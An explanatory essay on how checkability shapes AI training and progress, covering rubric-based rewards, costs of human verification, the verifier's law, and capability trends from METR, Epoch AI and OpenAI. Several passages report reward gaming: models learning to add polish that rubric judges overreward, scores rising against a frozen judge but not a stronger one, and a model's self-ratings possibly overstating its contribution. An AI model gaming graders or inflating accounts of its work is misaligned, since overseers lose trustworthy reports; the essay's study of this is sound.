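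Self-preference distorts comparisons between models more directly than it distorts training. In GRPO, all the answers in a group come from the same model, so if the judge gives each one the same bonus, subtracting the group's average removes the bonus. A preference for long answers or a particular style doesn't cancel, because the answers in a group differ in length and style. Training can therefore make a model's answers longer and more uniform even when they don't improve.

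### A proposal with good form and a poor idea

Suppose a model has to propose a study of whether sitting in the front row helps students learn. It proposes comparing the grades of students who choose the front row with those of students who choose the back. This comparison can't answer the question, because keen students may both sit at the front and study harder. A second, rougher proposal assigns seats at random, which solves the problem. A judge gives each proposal up to four points on five criteria.

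| Criterion | Chosen seats, first draft | Chosen seats, polished | Random seats, rough draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central idea | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Earlier research | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Detail of methods | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Risks and limitations | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Timetable and budget | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 11 |

Every score in the table is reasonable, but the polished version of the bad study scores six points higher in total than the good study. Training a model on the totals would teach it to add references and timetables, which are easier to produce than a better idea.

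One remedy is to multiply the other points by the share of points earned for the central idea. The polished study then gets 16 × 1/4 = 4 points, and the random one gets 7 × 4/4 = 7. But this works only if the judge grades the idea correctly. If the polished proposal promises to "account for differences between students" without explaining how, a careless judge might give its idea three points. It would then score 16 × 3/4 = 12 and win again. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term *vacuous credit* for cases where a judge gives a high score for empty assurances in place of the required content.

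*TIGER* (2026) describes another remedy, in which a separate model rewrites every research idea in neutral language before a judge scores it. This removes persuasive wording, but a judge that doesn't understand why the choice of seats matters will still miss the flaw.

Training on rubrics can also improve the substance of a proposal. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used published papers to produce research goals, each with ten criteria for a good plan. They trained a Qwen model to write plans of up to 750 words, which a frozen copy of the model graded using the criteria. The model being trained couldn't see the criteria. For 100 goals, machine learning experts compared plans from before and after training, and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time.

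The experts found the new plans more thorough 72.5% of the time and more likely to lead to good results 73.4% of the time. But they preferred them only 43.7% of the time for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility, because the plans had become more complicated. The model had therefore improved on the qualities that matter most in the seating example, though its presentation had become somewhat worse. This is the best evidence here that rubrics can help with research, although nobody carried out the plans.

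The gains also depended on when training stopped. After about 120 steps, the scores given by the frozen copy kept rising, but those given by a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did not. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. Even a panel of three stronger models agreed only modestly with the experts about individual plans, scoring 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

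### When an answer only looks finished

If a model can judge only whether a proposal looks complete, a system that relies on its judgments will stop at the first draft that looks complete, even if the idea is poor.

Suppose that 10% of a model's proposals contain a good idea. Unusual ideas may be harder to write up, so suppose also that 60% of the good proposals look finished, compared with 90% of the weak ones. A system that accepts the first proposal that looks finished will need an average of 1.15 attempts, and only 6.9% of the proposals it accepts will be good. About 31% of the rejected proposals will be good, so a reader looking for good ideas would do better to search those.

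Asking the model to keep revising doesn't solve this, because the revisions will fix whatever looks unfinished without changing the idea. The user has reason to continue while the score rises and to stop once it is perfect, but the score doesn't depend on whether the study would work.

It is safer to decide in advance how many proposals to produce and have a person examine their central ideas. A model can still help by screening the proposals if it is somewhat able to recognise good ideas. If 10% of proposals are good and a person needs five hours to assess each one, finding a good one takes 50 hours on average. If a model first accepts 80% of the good proposals and 40% of the weak ones, about 18% of those it passes on will be good, and finding one will take the person 27.5 hours on average.

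### The cost of human checking

Goel and colleagues' comparison took experts 225 hours, because three of them examined each pair of plans, with 45 minutes for each comparison. Having experts grade plans during training would take far longer. One pass through the 6,872 machine-learning goals, with eight plans for each, produces about 55,000 plans. At 20 minutes per plan, grading them would take one person about nine years of full-time work.

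Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this kind of human time will limit how much the economy gains from AI. They model the cost of checking a task as

$$\frac{w(S)\,t}{S},$$

where $t$ is the time before the outcome shows whether the work was right, $S$ is the checker's experience and $w(S)$ is the checker's wage. The delay is milliseconds for an error in code that a compiler can catch, but years for an investment in a new company. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But if a checker with twice the experience earns 2.5 times as much, checking becomes 25% more expensive.

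In this model, AI work is safely useful only if it costs less than human work and someone can afford to check it. More computing power lowers the cost of producing the work but doesn't directly lower the cost of checking it. AI can therefore cheaply do a growing number of tasks that nobody can afford to check, and competition encourages companies to use the unchecked work anyway. Using one AI system to check another may give false confidence if both make the same mistakes.

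Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of good checkers. People learn to spot mistakes partly by doing routine work, so companies that automate junior jobs may train fewer future experts. Murray's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *Seeing real value from AI*, describes research, cited in their paper, that found employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This is indirect evidence at most, because it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check work.

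The argument rests on a theoretical model, which probably overstates the burden of waiting. Its formula treats a check with a five-year delay as five times as burdensome as one with a one-year delay, because the checker remains responsible until the result is known. But an investor can wait for the results of 20 investments at once while working on something else.

The main reply is that better tools can help people check work faster. Catalini and colleagues accept this, and recommend investing in software that shows what AI systems did and in practice exercises that build expertise more quickly. Suppose a technical report makes 400 factual claims and each takes 15 minutes to check, for a total of 100 hours. If a tool shows the passage or calculation behind each claim and cuts the time per claim to three minutes, the total falls to 20 hours. DeepSeek's mathematicians similarly used a model's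 criticisms to help them grade new proofs.

Checking a random sample is faster still. If all 60 claims in a sample are correct, the error rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence, and the check takes three hours. But if the report's conclusion depends on a single false claim, the sample has only a 15% chance of including it. A tool that identifies which claims the conclusion depends on would help more than one that speeds up reading, provided it doesn't overlook the same claim that the model overlooked when writing the report.

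These tools are most useful when the obstacle is the length or difficulty of the work. They can reduce the cost of a drug trial by helping researchers choose which drugs to test and by finding errors in the data, but patients still have to take the drug. They can also help philosophers find the exact premise they disagree about, but can't determine who is right.

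## Whether checkability determines where progress is fast

Much of the work that lacks a reliable check is also work that AI still does poorly. Wei's verifier's law offers an explanation: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
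2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Computers can check many solutions at once.
4. The verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

One of Wei's examples is fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, a problem that AlphaEvolve worked on. A program can instantly test an arrangement for overlaps and rank it by the size of the outer hexagon. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

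The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument in November 2025, but focused on what a model needs in order to practise. It must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. An election has an exact result but fails the first requirement, because a campaign adviser can't rerun it with a different slogan.

The argument behind the law has four premises:

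1. Training improves the abilities that a check can score.
2. A cheap and accurate check allows much more of this training.
3. The improvement carries over only weakly to work that nobody scores.
4. Rubrics, model judges and other substitutes for a check are poor.

If all four are true, AI should advance fastest where the checks are best. Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

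Experiments with RLVR strongly support the claim that training improves performance on tasks that a check can score, even if much of the gain is greater reliability. Substitutes for such checks have had mixed results, since training on rubrics improved research plans but made medical answers less accurate. Most of the dispute is about how much training on checkable tasks improves a model at other tasks.

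### Learning without a check

Language models became good at conversation and translation even though neither can be checked exactly. They learned both mainly by predicting the next word in text that people had written. The text contains the correct next word, so a program can score every prediction, even in a passage whose quality nobody could grade.

Developers also had rough measures of quality. They could compare a model's translation with a person's, or ask people which of two replies they preferred. These measures are too unreliable to count as good checks, but they helped.

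This suggests a narrower version of the law. A model can approach the human standard by imitation where people have written plenty of good examples. A reliable check matters most for going well beyond that standard, because the model then needs feedback on its own attempts.

### How much a verdict teaches

A verdict of pass or fail contains very little information. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the verdict on one attempt contains, on average,

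$$-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is one bit when $p$ is 0.5, the highest possible value, and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.01. A model that learns by predicting text gets a correction at every word, but one that writes a 10,000-word solution may get a single verdict at the end. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning therefore teaches leading models much less per hour of computing than predicting text does.

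Fast checks help because they make it practical to collect a huge number of these verdicts, but they don't shorten the attempt itself. If a model takes 24 hours to attempt a task, replacing a one-hour check with an instant one saves only 4% of the total time. Training should therefore slow down as tasks get longer, however good the check is, unless the model can also learn from partial results.

### The evidence from benchmarks

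Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most benchmarks proposed so far, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. But as Wei acknowledges, hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare them with. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

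A better test is whether progress has sped up more on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) analyzes four measures of ability. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and compared how well each predicted results over the next six months.

Progress clearly accelerated on a general index of benchmark scores, on METR's time horizon, and on an index of mathematics tests. The best explanation was a split between reasoning models and others. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But they differed from earlier models in several ways, including more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, so the analysis can't show how much of the acceleration came from training on checkable tasks.

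The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Scores on it rose faster than some optimists expected. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) reports that Todd had predicted models would reach 32% by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and have deliberately tried to improve. Progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

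The remaining measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without any tools. A program can score this code, so the law would predict fast progress here too. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. But the WeirdML data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

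If that explanation is right, progress depends on what companies choose to train for as well as what they can check. Companies have good reasons besides checkability to choose code and mathematics. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code and discussion of their mistakes, and they pay for AI tools. AI companies also need programming for their own research. Conversation is harder to check, but companies invested heavily in it and it improved a great deal.

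Investment and checkability are hard to separate because each leads to more of the other. Training is more worthwhile when a task has a good check, and a company that wants to train for a task can pay experts to create one. Mathematics is checkable in large part because people wrote answer keys, built Lean and filled its library with theorems.

A good check doesn't guarantee success either. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, models could check proofs in Lean as often as they liked, but the best one settled only 3% of the open problems. Wei's law covers only solvable tasks, which is a sensible restriction but makes the law hard to disprove. Whenever AI fails at a task that is easy to check, a defender can say the task is impossible or AI needs more time.

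### METR's tests of judgment

METR compared the two kinds of work more directly in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It tested public models on skills relevant to AI research, updated its time-horizon measurements and added tasks that require judgment.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

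In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results show a gap in models' ability between the two kinds of work, but the verifier's law is mainly about how fast models improve. On designing evaluations, METR rated all models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". We can't tell whether this is faster or slower than a tenfold increase in time horizon, because the two measures have no common scale. METR also had only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

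The time horizons also have problems, since most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore better established than the claim about a working week. METR may have recruited more skilled people for harder tasks, which could also change the trend, but this has not been tested.

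If reinforcement learning is as inefficient as Ord argues, rapid progress may depend on rapidly increasing spending, which can't continue indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computation. But METR's figures showed no slowdown by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

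### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks, rather than benchmark tasks, without human help. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table below.

The last two rows are estimates from a standard curve,

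$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=a-b\log_2h,$$

where $s$ is the success rate on tasks that take a person $h$ hours. The two success rates in each column determine $a$ and $b$, taking 2.8 hours as the middle of the first group and 5.7 hours as the middle of the second.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated length for 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
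| Estimated length for 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these estimates, the length of task that agents completed half the time doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's 3.6 months. The length they completed 80% of the time barely changed. The same success rates can therefore make progress look fast or slow, depending on how reliable an agent has to be.

The estimates are rough, especially those for 80% success, which concern tasks much shorter than any in the table. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The figures exaggerate the agents' improvement if researchers learned to delegate more suitable tasks, and understate it if they became more ambitious.

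Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates that the time horizon on real work at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. An error of the size that ErnestScribbler considered could explain only a small part of this gap. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

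In an addendum, Naam lists three objections that critics have raised. The extrapolations use Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores, which may be the wrong measure. Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead of both companies. And some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

Impossible tasks matter a lot when the required success rate is high. If 20% of the tasks were impossible as described, for example because data was missing, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Suppose that 15% of OpenAI's tasks in October were impossible, whatever their length. The same calculation for the remaining tasks would give about 34 minutes for 80% success and 3.5 hours for 50%. The 34-minute figure is twice the earlier estimate, so the objection is serious. But if METR's figure of a working week refers to its usual 50% success rate, the gap between the benchmark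 and OpenAI's work is still more than tenfold.

Checkability may not be the main cause of that gap. Real work also involves vague instructions, private code the model has never seen, and systems too large to understand quickly. A task could have all these difficulties and still be easy to check once finished.

In OpenAI's results from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running trained models for users. Checkability does not explain this difference well, because engineers can test whether the code gives the right output and measure how fast it runs, while it can be much harder to tell whether an agent was right to ignore an odd reading during a training run.

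There are simpler explanations. If three-quarters of the monitoring tasks contained no problem, an agent that never raised an alarm could be right 75% of the time. Serving code may also be harder to write, because it has to run efficiently on particular chips and work with many other programs. We can't tell from OpenAI's success rates which of these explanations is right, but the rates do show that a task can be hard even when its result is easy to check.

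### Choosing experiments

Deciding which experiment to run requires judgment, but models have recently improved at it very quickly. *TasteVal* describes eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a model or making one resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so that the test doesn't just reward better programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for running AI.

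The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They then compared how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model needs 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months and did not accelerate.

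The two trends can differ so much because later improvements are usually harder to find. Suppose an expert's score rises quickly to 0.95 by 20 hours and then slowly to 1 by 40 hours. A model that reaches 1 by 20 hours and finishes at 1.05 has a multiplier of 2, although its final result is only 5% better. The multiplier is more useful when computing time limits research, and the final score is more useful when the quality of the result matters most.

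*TasteVal* is good evidence that models can learn a kind of judgment and apply it to problems they have not seen before. It is much weaker evidence against the verifier's law. The researchers deliberately chose problems that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and the law predicts fast progress on such problems. They also gave each model a problem to solve, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a research topic that will matter years later.

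### Progress before success

People may also miss progress on hard-to-check work if they ask only whether the result is good enough to use. In one experiment, a researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce a published study of AI debate. In the study, two programs argue about which digit an image shows, and one of them argues for a wrong digit. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six pixels before it decides. A correct reproduction requires training the judge and writing the program that plays the debate.

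Each model made three attempts, and the researcher counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, and all three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded. The number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, years earlier, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when judged only by success or failure. Some failed attempts came close, including one that left out a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two opponents cooperate.

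Steady improvement can look sudden because one failure spoils the whole attempt, as in any task with many steps. A model that meets each requirement 80% of the time, independently of the others, meets all 14 only 4% of the time. At 95% it meets them all 49% of the time, and at 99% it does so 87% of the time.

The experiment also suggests that whether a task is checkable depends partly on the solver. The earliest attempts were so poor that the 14 requirements would hardly have distinguished them, so training against those requirements would have taught the models little. Once models could produce partly correct programs, the same requirements became useful for ranking them. A task that seems impossible to train for may therefore become suitable as models improve.

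But this was a single programming task, and the original study had already shown what a correct solution should contain. Nobody can specify this for a research idea whose value is unknown. METR's ratings of evaluation designs are more relevant to that kind of work, and the improvement in those ratings over the past year may be another case of progress that came before useful results.

### Whether faster research spreads the gains

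Checkable skills could also improve other abilities by speeding up AI research. If models write code and run experiments faster, researchers may find better ways to train them for other tasks.

Anthropic's measurements suggest that AI is taking over more of this research. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request, with a person supervising. The estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings, so it could be too high if they overstate Claude's contribution.

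METR separately estimated that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld from publication much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only clearly defined tasks, so it doesn't show whether progress on less defined work sped up too.

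Even very fast agents can speed up research only so much if people still have to do part of it. If agents do a share $q$ of the work $k$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-q+q/k}$$

times as fast. Making 80% of the work ten times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 3.6. With infinitely fast agents, it would be 5. If the remaining 20% consists of choosing goals and judging results, those hard-to-check tasks determine how much faster research can become.

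The human share of research ideas may be shrinking. Researchers at OpenAI told the company that agents still had poor research judgment, and they credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are the opinions of a few people at one company, but they concern a kind of contribution that benchmarks miss.

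In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) separate progress in AI from its effects on society. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do.

That argument would hold even if checkability did not affect training. A hospital with software that reliably produces better staff schedules, for example, still has to negotiate new shifts with its nurses, train managers and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. The verifier's law may therefore predict which abilities improve first but not which industries change first.
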